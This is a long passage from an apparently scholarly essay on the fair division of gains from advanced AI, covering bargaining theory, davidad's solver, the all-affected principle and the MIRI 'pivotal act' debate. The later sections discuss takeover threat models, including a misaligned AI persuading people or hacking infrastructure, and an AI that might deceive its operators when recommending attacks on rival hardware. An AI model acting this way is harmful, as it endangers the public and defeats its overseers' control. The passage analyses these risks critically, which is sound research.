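The principle has limits, some of which the chapter concedes. Someone deeply in love has a great deal at stake in whom the other person marries but gets no vote, so some choices have to be protected from other people's stakes. A developer could reasonably claim this protection for research on a chess program, but not for a project that could kill people who have no part in it. The chapter also lacks a complete method for adding up the stakes of a country's citizens or a firm's members.

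A developer's lead should count towards its share of the gains to the extent that it reflects what the developer could achieve without endangering or overpowering anyone. For example, a developer can fairly charge for a better drug-discovery system. Being able to finish a dangerous system first gives a developer bargaining power, but no fair claim to a larger share.

Weaker parties can also improve their position before they bargain. The chapter describes how trade unions do this by making the employer worse off if there is no agreement. If South and its neighbours jointly withheld chips or electricity that North needed, and this lowered North's disagreement point from 40 to 20, the Nash solution would move from 65 for North and 35 for South to 55 and 45.

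### Davidad's bargaining solver

In 2022 David Dalrymple, writing as davidad, proposed using software to work out such a bargain. *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI* sketches a system that would help end the acute risk period without simply imposing any one party's wishes.

1. Representatives of the stakeholders use an agenda-setting system to agree on which principles and outcomes are open to negotiation.
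2. AI services build a formal model of the world, which people check piece by piece. The software records where stakeholders defer to one another and where they agree to disagree.
3. Other AI services, which he calls elicitors, help stakeholders to state what they want in the language of that model. Some elicitors search for futures that satisfy the stated wishes but that people would hate, so that stakeholders can correct what they said.
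4. A learning algorithm looks for policies that do well under various weightings of these preferences, while a simulator confronts each policy with bad cases.
5. The bargaining solver calculates how much each policy is worth to each stakeholder and selects a bargain that is Pareto-optimal, another term for Pareto-efficient. Where the solver needs a random draw, it takes it from a public source that anyone can verify.
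6. The stakeholders receive reports on the chosen policy and on where the world is heading without it. They then decide whether to deploy the policy, by weighted majority vote or by some procedure that a weighted majority prefers.

The deployed policy would run for a limited time, perhaps some decades, while people worked on a more lasting solution.

Davidad did not say which bargaining solution the solver should use, and many different policies can be Pareto-optimal. Suppose North and South each get 10 units if nothing changes, and the solver compares three policies.

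| Policy | North | South | Product of gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 60 | 20 | 50 × 10 = 500 |
| Y | 45 | 40 | 35 × 30 = 1,050 |
| Z | 40 | 35 | 30 × 25 = 750 |

Policy Z is eliminated because Y is better for both North and South. X and Y are both Pareto-optimal, and a solver that uses Nash's rule picks Y. Suppose instead that North's four provinces are separate stakeholders, each with the same preferences as North had. The product for X becomes 50⁴ × 10, or 62.5 million, and the product for Y becomes 35⁴ × 30, or about 45 million. The solver switches to X, and South's share falls from 40 units to 20, although nobody's preferences have changed.

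The main weakness of Dalrymple's proposal is that the bargain could be politically very hard to organise. Kolly and Segerie raise this objection in *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment*, which Dalrymple proofread. Somebody must decide whether the stakeholders are countries, religions, companies or generations, who represents them, how much weight each gets, and how to measure their gains and losses. The solver cannot make these decisions because it needs them as inputs. Kolly and Segerie also object that the major laboratories would have to stop building larger models for at least a year while the work went on.

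The solver's calculations do not include people whom no stakeholder represents. These people would depend on the safety limits that apply to every policy. In the discussion below his proposal, davidad suggests that these limits could guarantee everyone enough resources for at least their previous standard of living. Such a guarantee would protect outsiders from ruin but would not give them any of the gains.

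Nobody carried out the plan in its original form. In March 2024 Dalrymple added a note calling the draft largely outdated and referring readers to Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme he was leading at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funder. ARIA's call for proposals, *Safeguarded AI* (2024), offered £3.4 million for work on how society should govern such systems. The open problems it listed still included which bargaining solutions could best handle irreconcilable differences over goals and risks. ARIA chose six teams.

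The programme changed course in November 2025. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that every frontier model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected, so he now expected many of the abilities the programme had planned to develop to arrive soon anyway. ARIA cancelled the part of the programme that was to build them, which included an intended £18 million grant to a non-profit organisation. It planned to put the money and effort into a broader set of tools for mathematical proof instead, with a formally verified firewall as the leading candidate for a demonstration. Dalrymple did not mention bargaining, and his reason for the change, the speed of AI progress, is no evidence against the solver. But the question of who chooses and weights the stakeholders is as open as it was in 2022.

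### Abundance, and goods that stay scarce

Drexler hopes that growth will make the division of resources less contentious. Suppose North and South start with half each and total resources grow a thousandfold. Suppose also that each country values growth on a base-10 logarithmic scale, so that every tenfold increase in its resources adds 1. An even split is then worth 3.00 to each. If North takes 90 per cent, its holding grows 1,800-fold, which is worth 3.26, only 0.26 more than an even split. South's holding grows 200-fold, which is worth 2.30.

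Suppose North could fight for a larger share of the resources, with 90 per cent going to the winner, 10 per cent to the loser, and nothing destroyed. If North valued resources in direct proportion to their quantity, it would fight whenever its chance of winning exceeded 50 per cent. With logarithmic utility, it would fight only if that chance exceeded 73 per cent.

But the figure is also 73 per cent if resources do not grow at all. Under logarithmic utility, going from half to nine-tenths of the total raises North's utility by 0.26 and going from half to one-tenth lowers it by 0.70, whatever the total is. Growth therefore makes North more peaceful only if a fight puts that growth at risk. If losing would leave North with what it has today, North needs a 92 per cent chance of winning before it prefers to fight. Drexler's case depends heavily on this danger to growth, and *Paretotopian Goal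 Alignment* argues that trying to take everything has a negative expected value once the risk of conflict is included.

Drexler also recognises that the logarithm is an imperfect guide. *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* compares going from $100,000 a year to $200,000 with going from $100 million to $200 million. Both are doublings, so they count equally on a logarithmic scale, but most people would care far more about the first. If decision-makers feel the same, the extra 0.26 is worth even less to them than the formula implies. This argument applies only if they face the whole thousandfold increase as a single decision. Drexler stresses that a series of smaller decisions is different, and AI may well bring a series. Governments that expected the economy to grow by half in the next five years would have much the same reasons to compete as they have now, and the same could be true five years later.

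The argument is weakest for goods that growth cannot multiply, such as status. Even a thousandfold increase in wealth cannot put everyone first. Status is the least serious case, though, because people can live well without being first. Drexler imagines a future in which the billionaires remain the richest and build starships, while the poorest people have only orbital spacecraft. Some would still resent the gap, but few would prefer to go back to poverty.

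Military advantage is more serious, because security depends on relative strength. After a 90/10 split, South is 200 times richer than before but faces a neighbour with nine times its resources. Drexler answers that defensive technology could make South safe despite the gap, though he says the question needs more investigation. But good defences could also protect the gains from a land grab. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, warns that the first country to take resources in space could come to dominate other countries without attacking them or even making them poorer. It suggests that star systems may be easy to defend, in which case whoever settled them first would keep them indefinitely.

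Political control stays scarce no matter how rich everyone becomes. If North's share of the votes in a joint government rises from 50 to 90 per cent, South's falls to 10. South may be 200 times richer, but North can outvote it on everything, including whether South keeps its wealth. Growth cannot compensate South for that loss, because anything North offered in return would depend on North's continued goodwill. A fair agreement would have to divide control separately from wealth, and more equally than wealth.

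### Agreeing to share before anyone has won

People can agree on a division more easily while nobody knows who will come out ahead. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests that the United States and China could promise each other that whoever reaches superintelligence first will respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. Each country should prefer a guaranteed 20 per cent of power and resources to a 20 per cent chance of controlling everything. The same reasoning applies within a country. Today, almost every American might support rules that stop a small group from seizing the government, because almost nobody expects to belong to that group.

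The bargain depends on people valuing extra resources less as they get more of them. With linear utility, a sure 20 units and a 20 per cent chance of 100 are worth the same. If welfare is instead the square root of resources, the sure 20 units are worth 4.5 and the gamble is worth 2. North, the favourite, also benefits from the bargain. If it has an 80 per cent chance of winning all 100 units, racing is worth 8 to it, while a guaranteed 80 units are worth 8.9.

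With these odds, South would accept any guaranteed share above 4 units, and North would accept any agreement that left it more than 64. South's share can lie between 4 and 36 units, and Nash's solution gives it about 18. If North's chance rises to 95 per cent, the range shrinks to between 0.25 and 9.75. Once North has won, it has no selfish reason to give South anything. South should want an early agreement, because the best one it can get becomes worse as North extends its lead.

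Overconfidence can prevent the bargain even while the race is open. If North and South each believe they have an 80 per cent chance of winning, each demands at least 64 units, but there are only 100 to divide. In this example, no agreement is possible once both put their own chances above about 71 per cent. Leaders who have just spent hundreds of billions on data centres may well be that optimistic. An independent assessment of who is ahead could help bring their estimates closer together, but it could also remove the uncertainty that makes sharing attractive to both.

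Keeping the promise is the harder problem. North would have to hand over South's share when it no longer needed South and might no longer fear it. Ordinary treaties rely on the injured side's ability to retaliate, but here the winner may be too strong for retaliation to matter. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* notes that countries already fail to reach agreements they would all prefer, such as a complete end to biological weapons, because they cannot verify or enforce them. It predicts that advanced AI will help by providing better means of commitment and forms of monitoring that protect secrets. But those tools would come too late for this bargain if they arrived only at the end of the race.

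Enforcement would therefore have to begin before the race is decided. Each side would need to be able to see roughly what the other was building, so that neither could win in secret. Each would also need to hold something of value from the start, such as shares in the other's companies or physical control over some of the computers on which the other's systems run. The most direct protection would be to design the systems themselves so that they refused orders to break the agreement, and to let both sides inspect them. All these safeguards are weaker than they look, because a government with superintelligence might seize the shares, recapture the computers or retrain the systems. They are much better than a signed promise, however, if they make a breach slow and visible while the other side can still respond. (Which institutions could run them is a separate question.)

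### A minimum for everyone

A bargain between North and South can be fair to both and still leave out everyone else. Bostrom and colleagues ask what people with no bargaining power are owed in a transition to superintelligence. To avoid depending on one theory of justice, they look for features of the transition that should lead people with very different political views to give certain standards more weight than they do in ordinary politics. They arrive at three such standards for allocating benefits.

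Universal benefit means that everyone alive at the transition, and anyone else it could harm, gets some share of the gains, because they all bear some of the risk. The paper's example is a little girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI. She would share the danger, so fairness requires that she also receive a commensurate share of the benefits if things go well. Nobody could be compensated after a catastrophe, so the compensation has to be for exposure to the risk. The paper cautions that a general rule of this kind could discourage useful experiments if people had to pay for the risks they create but earned nothing for the benefits they bring to others.

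If commensurate compensation only has to offset the risk, universal benefit rules out uncompensated risk but does not guarantee a fair share. For example, if the girl's life is worth 10 units without AI and the project has a 5 per cent chance of killing her, she needs at least 10/0.95, or about 10.53 units, when it succeeds. That only restores her expected welfare to 10, as a transfer of 1.53 units did for B. The developer could give everyone on Earth only this minimum and keep the entire surplus.

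The second standard is called epsilon-magnanimity, after the Greek letter mathematicians use for a very small quantity. It requires that when a tiny fraction of total resources could achieve something that people value and that hardly anyone opposes except on grounds of cost, someone provides that fraction. Bostrom and colleagues imagine an economy so large that 5 per cent of it would give every human being $40,000 a year and excellent healthcare. The world economy would have to grow to between 50 and 75 times its 2017 size, or double about six times. At that level of wealth, whether the rich give anything at all matters much more than whether they give 1 or 10 per cent. The priority is therefore to minimise the chance that they give nothing, and raising the average amount matters less.

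This demand is modest, so it may be the easiest to get powerful people to accept. But it could easily be met in a world that many would find intolerable, such as one where a ruler owned 95 per cent of everything and gave the other 5 per cent to the population as a basic income.

Continuity, the remaining standard, addresses part of that worry. It calls for enough stability that people can make and keep agreements while the winners are still unknown, and no more upheaval in wealth and power than the transition requires. The upheaval could be concentration, in which a few people end up with much more than before, or permutation, in which people change places in the ranking without the gaps growing. The paper argues that most people's appetite for power, like their appetite for wealth, declines quickly as they get more. They would much rather be certain of controlling their own lives than have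 a 10 per cent chance of controlling ten people's lives and a 90 per cent chance of controlling nobody's, not even their own.

People who are poor today have less reason to want continuity, because they would gain on average if the transition reshuffled everyone's position at random. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people who favour redistribution for unselfish reasons usually want smaller gaps, and would not be satisfied if a few of the poor changed places with a few of the rich. That is a good answer to anyone who hopes for a reshuffle, but it offers little to someone who thinks the present gaps are already unjust. If everyone's income grew a thousandfold, someone living on $1,000 a year would have $1 million a year, and someone receiving $1 billion would have $1 trillion. Such a transition would meet all three standards, but whether the poorer person could accept it would depend mostly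 on what the trillion could buy, and above all on whether it could buy control of governments.

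## Whose interests count and who may refuse

Requiring a minimum share for everyone alive is generous compared with the standards governments usually apply. The state that hosts a pivotal project might check only that its own citizens gain, while other people would want to include future generations, animals or even AI systems. The same project can pass or fail depending on who is counted.

Suppose a project raises the welfare of each of the host country's 300 million citizens by 5 units. It also ruins some foreign industries, which lowers the welfare of each of the 7.9 billion people abroad by 0.1 units, and its power stations destroy the habitat of many wild animals.

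| Who counts | What the project does to them | Strict Pareto test |
|---|---|---|
| Citizens of the host country | Each gains 5 units | Passes |
| Everyone alive | People abroad each lose 0.1 units | Fails, but compensation could fix it |
| Future people | Most of them would not exist without the project | No clear answer |
| Other beings with interests | Animals lose their habitat | Fails, and money cannot compensate them |

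The citizens could cover all the losses abroad by giving up about 2.6 units each, and each would still keep 2.4. But a test confined to citizens gives them no reason to do so.

The narrow test has some merit, because a government answers to its own voters and may reasonably spend their taxes on them first. It may build hospitals for its own people before anyone else's, but it may not test weapons upwind of its neighbours. A pivotal project is more like the weapons test, because it could kill people abroad.

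### The all-affected principle

The usual argument for including foreigners is the all-affected principle, which holds that everyone affected by a decision should be able to influence it. It descends from an old legal maxim that what touches all must have the approval of all. Warren (2017), in *The All Affected Interests Principle*, traces its appeal to the basic intuition that democracy is for letting people govern themselves together, by giving them a say in the decisions that shape their lives, so that they are not at the mercy of forces they can hardly control.

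Angell and Huseby (2020), in *The All Affected Principle*, point out that a full version of the principle must specify which interests count, and whether a decision has to affect them actually, probably or only possibly. A project with a 5 per cent chance of killing everyone possibly affects every person on Earth but probably kills nobody, and whether it actually does so will be known only when it is too late to ask anyone. Only the "possibly" version is therefore useful for risks of this kind.

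The main objection is that the principle cannot determine who should have a vote, which is what its supporters want it to do. Whom a decision affects depends on what people decide, and that depends on who took part. To avoid this circularity, the political theorist Robert Goodin would include everyone whom any possible decision might affect. *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* argues that this reading is the only coherent one, but that it makes the principle useless for its original purpose because nearly everyone would have a vote on nearly everything.

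That is a serious problem for a town council, but much less serious for a decision to launch superintelligence, where "everyone" is a sensible answer. The problem returns for smaller decisions inside the project, such as where to put a data centre, because eight billion people cannot usefully vote on each one. According to the same critique, rights based on interests also need not be equal. If the old gain more from an early launch and the young risk more years of life, it does not follow from the principle alone that each person should have one vote.

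### People who do not exist yet

A Pareto test is hard to apply to future people because it compares each person's welfare under the plan with the same person's welfare under the baseline. A child comes from one particular egg and sperm, so parents who conceive a month later have a different child. A transition to advanced AI would change where people work, whom they meet and when they start families. Within a few generations, almost nobody alive would have existed without the transition. Derek Parfit named this puzzle the non-identity problem.

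Under a careful plan, people in 2200 might have 60 units of welfare each, while a careless plan would lead to different people with 20 units each, whose lives would still be worth living. The careful plan would not have been better for the people in the careless world, since under it they would never have been born. The careless plan seems clearly worse, yet by the Pareto test it harms no one.

Restricting the test to people who exist either way would ignore almost everyone who lives after the next century or so. Human extinction would then count as a loss only to those now alive and any others who would have been born in any case. Scoring non-existence as 0 instead would make every plan that changes who is born fail the test. Each person in the careless world gains 20 units by existing, but each person whom the careful plan would have produced loses 60. The careful plan also fails, because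 it deprives the people of the careless world of their 20 units.

It works better to compare positions, such as the worst-off tenth of people in 2200 under each plan. This shows that the careless plan is worse, at least when the two populations are about the same size. If one plan leads to 10 billion people at 60 units and another to 50 billion at 50, comparing positions doesn't show which is better, and people who agree about everything else disagree about that. Future people therefore need separate protections, such as a decent minimum for later generations and a duty to keep important decisions reversible.

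Tännsjö argues in *Future People, the All Affected Principle, and the Limits of the Aggregation* that we cannot affect people who live several generations after us, so the all-affected principle does not require us to include them. This answers the objection that the principle requires votes from people who cannot vote. But the argument concerns only who should have a say, so someone could accept it and still think it very important how well later people live.

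### Animals and AI systems

A being has moral status if its interests matter for its own sake. Animals that can suffer have a strong claim to it, but a strict Pareto test cannot accommodate them, because every new road or field leaves some animal worse off. Limiting the suffering a transition may cause them is more workable than letting someone veto it on their behalf.

It is uncertain whether AI systems have interests to count. Perrier (2026), in *Post-AGI Economies*, gives each agent a weight between 0 and 1 for its standing as a bearer of welfare, and includes every agent with a weight above 0 in the Pareto comparison. The size of a positive weight does not affect the comparison, so a system with a weight of 0.01 could block a change just as a human could. Even a small chance that a chatbot has interests would then be enough to give it a veto.

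Perrier also notes that AI systems can copy, merge and split themselves, which makes it unclear how many agents there are. A company could run a million copies of a system that likes its plans and present them as a million beneficiaries, and a rival could create a million objectors. Perrier requires that welfare status be fixed at the relevant time, or follow from a rule that gives the same result in every institutional setting. This would prevent anyone from changing who counts partway through, but it wouldn't establish that the right beings are counted.

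### Four people who refuse

A strict Pareto rule gives everyone whose interests count a veto and a reason to bluff. Someone who would gain 1 unit can claim to lose 5 and demand compensation. If millions do this, there may not be enough to compensate them all.

*A problem shared by many different alignment targets*, a post about what goals a powerful AI should have, argues that for a large group, every conceivable action, including doing nothing, makes somebody worse off. But if doing nothing is the baseline, it makes nobody worse off by definition. Vetoes therefore protect the baseline, however bad it is. A near-Pareto test, which tolerates small losses, is less rigid, but somebody still has to decide which losses count.

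A dictator's welfare might be 100 units while he rules and 40 in comfortable retirement. A theory can disregard the 60 units he would lose on the ground that he had no right to benefit from controlling people who never agreed to it. It should still count his interests in staying alive and having a fair trial, which he shares with everyone else. But the test then needs a prior judgement about whose power is legitimate. Most people would agree about a general who seized office by force, but fewer would agree about a hereditary king or an elected president who has packed the courts. A developer could call any government that opposed it illegitimate and ignore that government's losses.

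A billionaire whose fortune doubles while a thousand others overtake him loses only his rank. Any change in the order moves somebody down, so letting people veto a loss of rank would freeze the order, which is a good reason not to allow it. Impartiality requires the same treatment for B, the citizen in the earlier example whose welfare fell as C pulled further ahead. Calling the billionaire's complaint envy and B's a concern for justice merely because B is poorer would be arbitrary. The better distinction is between losing rank and becoming vulnerable to those who rank higher. If C's lead can pay for judges or an army, B loses security whether or not B minds being behind, and the billionaire would have the same complaint if the people who overtook him could dominate him.

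It is harder to justify overruling the believer, who thinks that nobody should ever create a superintelligence and whose mind no payment would change. *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare* (Chang, 2000) explains that economists generally define a person's utility as the satisfaction of her preferences over states of the world. On that definition, she loses if superintelligence is built, even if she ends up healthier and richer. A theory could count only her preferences about her own life and leave out what philosophers call external preferences, which concern what other people do or have. The practical reason for leaving them out is that people's convictions conflict. If another believer thinks that humanity has a duty to build superintelligence, and both have vetoes, their vetoes would rule out both building it and deciding not to.

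But this discount would also exclude the views of people who opposed slavery without being slaves, and of most people who speak for animals. An impartial theory would also have to disregard enthusiasts who long for a civilisation among the stars, although their hopes often appear among the benefits of a transition. It seems fairer to deny the believer a veto but let her argue and vote like anyone else. The risk to her own life counts in full, and so does her wish to live without AI in her own home and community.

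The last of the four wants other people harmed. Chang would exclude the satisfaction of racist and malicious preferences from social welfare, and draws on two examples. In one, from the philosopher Bernard Williams, a prejudiced majority finds the mere presence of a small minority disagreeable, so removing the minority might increase total welfare. In the other, from the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen, a poor man's welfare rises from 3 to 8 and a rich man's falls from 10 to 7, either because the government taxed the rich man to help the poor one or because it let the poor man torture him for pleasure. A theory based only on welfare levels must rank the two cases equally.

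The utilitarian R. M. Hare replied that such cases are fantasies, because no real persecutor's pleasure outweighs the victims' suffering. Chang answers that it is enough to change the number of people. If each victim loses 10,000 units and each persecutor gains 1, the total gain exceeds the total loss when there are 10,001 persecutors per victim. That ratio is plausible in a world of eight billion people if the minority is small enough.

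Ignoring malice departs less from impartiality than the other discounts do, because everyone can claim the same protection from everyone else. But someone must still decide what counts as malice. A man who wants his daughter's murderer in prison wants another person to suffer, but most people would not call him malicious.

Someone with a very persuasive AI might avoid all these judgements by changing the objectors' minds. Perrier treats an AI's unregulated interference with how people form preferences as a harm that ordinary prices don't reflect, and distinguishes it from a person's own learning or the effect of public information. If the developer's AI manipulated the believer into welcoming superintelligence, her new preference should not count as agreement.

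### Sen's liberal paradox

These discounts rely on a line between a person's own life and other people's. Sen (1970) proved in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* that even modest respect for that line can conflict with the Pareto principle. He gives sleeping on one's back or belly as an example of a choice that belongs to one person alone, even if a nosy majority has strong views about it.

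His best-known example has two characters, Prude and Lewd, and one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, a novel once notorious for its sex scenes. Futility Closet's *The Liberal Paradox* (2020) sets out how they rank the three possible outcomes:

| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lewd | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it | Nobody reads it |
| Prude | Nobody reads it | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it |

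1. Whether Lewd reads the book or nobody does is Lewd's own business. Lewd would rather read it, so "Lewd reads" ranks above "nobody reads".
2. Whether Prude reads it or nobody does is Prude's business. Prude would rather not, so "nobody reads" ranks above "Prude reads".
3. Both prefer that Prude read it rather than Lewd, so by the Pareto principle "Prude reads" ranks above "Lewd reads".

The ranking is circular, so whichever outcome society picks, another ranks above it. If each decides for himself whether to read the book, Lewd reads it, although both would rather Prude read it instead. A powerful AI instructed to carry out every Pareto improvement would take the book from Lewd and make Prude read it.

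The conflict arises from what Mapping Ignorance, a science site, calls "meddlesome" preferences. If Prude and Lewd each cared only about his own reading, the conflict would disappear. But ignoring meddlesome preferences means ignoring the believer's convictions too. *The impossibility of a Paretian republican* finds the same kind of conflict for republican freedom, meaning that nobody has the power to interfere in a person's life at will, and suggests that restricting preferences is not an easy solution.

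Chang's solution is to let people trade their rights. Prude may promise to read the book if Lewd promises not to, and if they make no deal, each keeps control of his own reading. This is better than letting a planner or an AI enforce what both prefer, because each can still refuse. Trading is less reassuring when one party owns a superintelligence and the other is a poor villager, who might sign away important protections for very little without understanding the terms. Some rights should therefore not be tradable during a transition, even if that occasionally blocks a deal both sides want.

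### An AI that obeys the majority

*A problem shared by many different alignment targets* gives an extreme example of the worry about other people's preferences. Suppose an AI must choose any option that would beat every alternative in a head-to-head vote, and that 51 per cent of people agree about everything. If this majority even slightly preferred that the AI hurt the other 49 per cent as much as possible, the AI would have to do it.

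Majority rule is safe partly because oppressing a minority can be harmful or risky for the majority too. In ordinary politics, a majority that barely cares about persecuting a minority will not risk a civil war to do it. A pivotal AI could remove that protection by letting the majority persecute people without loss or risk to itself. This scenario illustrates the danger but is a poor prediction, since it is hard to imagine half of humanity agreeing on such persecution.

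The natural remedy is to count how strongly people feel, and the post tests a version that rescales everyone's preferences to have the same variance across all the options. Suppose Bob finds one option acceptable and all the others equally worthless. With N options, rescaling puts his favourite about √N units above the rest. For an ordinary person who likes half the options and dislikes the other half, the gap is 2 units. If eight billion such people all opposed Bob, their opposition would total 16 billion units, so he would win once there were more than about 2.6 × 10²⁰ options. An AI choosing among all possible designs for its successor would have far more than that.

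Another remedy is to make the majority unsure of winning. Yudkowsky has long discussed an AI that would carry out humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition", roughly what people would want if they knew more and thought better. In the parliamentary version, each person has a delegate, and the delegates negotiate as if each side's chance of winning equalled its share of the vote. A majority of 51 per cent therefore expects a 49 per cent chance of losing and has good reason to compromise.

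However, this rewards cruelty. Suppose ten people negotiate, and one of them, Bill, believes that all the others deserve to suffer. He has a 10 per cent chance of getting his way. If his plan would leave each of them 50 units worse off, each expects to lose 5 units and will concede up to that much to make him drop it. If it would leave them each 5,000 units worse off, they will each concede up to 500. North gained in the same way by threatening South's laboratories, but Bill gains without making a deliberate threat, because he sincerely wants the others to suffer.

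The post's remedy is to give each person meaningful influence over which preferences about her the AI adopts. It argues that an AI that already wants to hurt someone will find ways around the rules meant to restrain it, so the protection has to come earlier, when the AI acquires its goals. Neither the 51 per cent nor Bill could then make the AI want a person to suffer without her having a say. The post regards this as necessary for safety but not sufficient, and accepts that such an AI would no longer simply do what a group wants.

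That is a much better safeguard than a general veto, because the believer could protect her own life without controlling everyone else's. Someone must still decide which preferences concern whom. The dictator will say that a wish to remove him from office is a preference about him, while his citizens will say it is about them. The Prude and Lewd example shows that the safeguard would also sometimes block changes that everyone prefers, but protection against persecution is worth that loss.

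One commenter on the post doubted that anyone would build such an AI first, because he expected developers to find instruction-following systems easier to build and to prefer their own goals to everyone's. The post's author replied that an obedient system could be a step towards one that acts for all humanity, and that a coalition of governments strong enough to enforce a pause might later decide to build one. The commenter is probably right that obedient systems will come first. But an operator could use an obedient AI to persecute a minority, so people outside the project would need protection from the operator as well.

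## Whether a single actor may act alone

Fair bargains, minimum shares and a say over preferences about oneself all take time and require a developer willing to listen. A group of writers associated with MIRI doubts there will be enough time. They think a developer with a sufficiently capable AI may have to end the acute risk period first and consult others afterwards.

### The case for acting alone

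The case comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky and two of his colleagues at MIRI, Nate Soares and Rob Bensinger, mostly in posts and comments from 2022. Put together, it has four premises and a conclusion:

1. If AI development continues as it is, somebody will build an AGI that destroys civilisation.
2. Governments and other institutions will not prevent this in time.
3. Some developer will be able to prevent it with an AI of its own.
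4. That developer can make the world safe without deciding what humanity does afterwards.
5. So the developer should act, even though nobody has authorised it.

Yudkowsky expects catastrophe because AI could overtake people quickly and nobody knows how to give it the goals they intend. *Summary of “AGI Ruin”*, a reader's digest of his best-known essay on the subject, gives the example of AlphaZero, which became superhuman at Go within days. A misaligned AI would not need a body, because it could persuade people to carry out its plans or hack the infrastructure they depend on. According to Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, Yudkowsky and Soares argue in a later book that such an AI would have goals. They say a chess engine "wants" to win in the sense that it defends its pieces and lays traps, and that training a mind to succeed also trains it to want. They expect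 companies to have great trouble steering what it wants.

Soares thinks nobody can simply decide to leave AGI unbuilt, because chips are plentiful and many people have access to them. He would prefer that a healthy and competent worldwide collaboration manage the transition, but he sees none and expects little from design by committee. He therefore thinks that managing the transition falls to whoever happens to be in a position to do it.

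That would give a few people enormous power, and Soares agrees that they must not use it to decide how the future goes. He says the developer has a duty to stop the world from destroying itself and then leave that decision to "some healthy process" that allows for moral growth. The developer should not lock in the values of its staff, its country, or even everyone now alive. Soares asks readers to imagine that an ancient civilisation such as Rome had locked in its morals two thousand years ago. For the same reason, he rejects an immediate, binding vote of all humanity on every aspect of the future. He does not specify the healthy process, but he thinks much of the problem goes away if the developer ends the emergency before making any lasting decision and then refuses to hurry.

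Soares gives several reasons for expecting developers to honour this duty. Anyone who can align a powerful AI must be very competent and sane, and he expects such people to see the moral hazard too. Most people would do badly even by their own standards if they locked in their present morals, so they have a selfish reason to leave the question open. The researchers he regards as serious already want to avoid leaving a personal mark on the future, and they say it should not matter who does the job. Once the danger has passed, people would also have time for the kind of patient work that has solved other hard problems in science.

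The argument also depends on the moral premise that someone may impose a drastic measure on others without their permission when nothing else will save them. Most people accept this for a neighbour who breaks down a door to put out a fire. But the neighbour can see the fire, damages only a door, and gains no lasting power over the people inside. A developer would be relying on a forecast, might kill the people it meant to save, and would still have the most powerful technology in the world afterwards.

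### The forecast and the means

The chess comparison does not fully support Yudkowsky and Soares's argument. A chess engine pursues its goal only within the game and does not try to stop people from closing the program. The comparison is more apt now that companies are building agents that pursue goals in the real world. But an agent can pursue a goal without pursuing it strongly enough, or planning far enough ahead, to overthrow the people who run it.

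The likelihood of the catastrophe also matters. Suppose a pivotal act removes every other danger if it works, but may itself kill everyone. Acting improves humanity's chances only if the act is less likely to be fatal than inaction. Someone who puts the default risk at 95 per cent could accept an act with a 90 per cent chance of killing everyone, while someone who puts it at 10 per cent should reject anything above 10. The act must also be safer than the best alternative, which may not be inaction. If regulation would cut the risk from 95 to 40 per cent, an act with a 50 per cent chance of killing everyone is more dangerous than regulating.

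Yudkowsky thinks no weak AI could stop everyone else from building AGI. In a passage that Critch quotes in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, he argues that this takes a lot of power, and that a system with that much power isn't safe merely because it is weak in other ways. The developer would have to trust a dangerous system, probably the first of its kind, with an enormous task.

This fits badly with the expectation of catastrophe. If alignment is so hard that almost every developer will fail at it, the developer who plans to save the world will probably fail too, and Soares himself calls that by far the most likely outcome. If alignment is easy enough for this developer to be confident, its rivals have a fair chance of succeeding too, and the emergency is smaller. The case for acting alone is strongest if the difficulty lies in between, so that a careful developer with time to spare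 succeeds and a hurried one does not. That may well be so, but the main American developers are often only a few months apart, which leaves little time to be careful.

A developer could also succeed technically but lose control of the AI within days. One critic predicted that, unless a major government or a coalition backed the team, the nearest authority would arrest its members and put the AI to other uses. Another commenter argued that a project with less technical power needs more political support. Only someone who could build an all-powerful aligned machine in a basement could ignore politics. A developer that meant to act alone would therefore probably need a state's backing, and the "single actor" would be a government.

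### What the intention to act does

In the first of his two posts from 2022, Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, agrees that AGI could cause human extinction, and that if the world lets every project continue, one of them will probably build an unsafe AGI. But he denies that the leading developer should therefore use its AI to destroy everyone else's hardware. He had met at least a dozen people who seriously believed that it should.

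Critch thinks arguments for acting alone wrongly assume that the developer has to do everything itself. Long before it has AGI, a company will probably have other capabilities that surprise people. It can show these to neutral, influential outsiders who had not believed in the danger, and they can then help regulate the technology.

Much of the post argues that a plan to act alone does harm before anyone carries it out. Critch means any plan to shut down all other AGI projects by force, in which he includes hacking, sabotage of hardware, threats, and automated media campaigns to close competitors down by legal means. A developer with such a plan must hire people who can tolerate a hostile attitude to the rest of the world. Other institutions will notice and become unwilling to work with it. As the team grows and its members no longer know each other well, they will begin to suspect newcomers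 of disloyalty to the plan. Once the team has a powerful technology, its members will feel pressure to use it before competitors can stop them, which will leave them badly placed to judge whether they should use it at all.

Staff move between companies, so rivals will also learn that one developer is willing to invade their property. They may fear for their lives as well as their computers, because an attack on hardware could go wrong and hurt people. They will then take more risks to get AGI first, partly so that their own ideas about safety prevail. In his second post, Critch adds that, from a chief executive's point of view, an employee who would attack other companies for the greater good might one day leave with a thumb drive and use an AGI against the employer.

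These are predictions made without an example to study, since Critch believed in 2022 that no successful laboratory had adopted such a plan. Still, they depend only on ordinary fear and secrecy, not on whether he is right about how dangerous AGI is. If Yudkowsky's estimate of the danger is correct, a race between frightened developers is even worse.

Critch thinks humanity should develop ways to disable hardware quickly, such as non-nuclear electromagnetic pulses, for use against an AGI that has escaped onto the internet or a country that is developing AGI recklessly. But he objects to AGI developers planning and building these weapons. An AI that carried out such an attack, or merely recommended it, might be deceiving its operators. A company with such a weapon would also have a conflict of interest, because it would be deciding whether to use it against its own competitors.

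In the second post, he instead proposes a pivotal process, in which several states and companies each do part of the work. He thinks this is safer because the change comes piece by piece rather than transforming the whole world at once. He also thinks it is easier, since nobody has to recruit people who think like villains or repeatedly alarm every other institution. He admits that the coordination problems are very difficult and does not predict that humanity will solve them.

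### Yudkowsky's and Bensinger's replies

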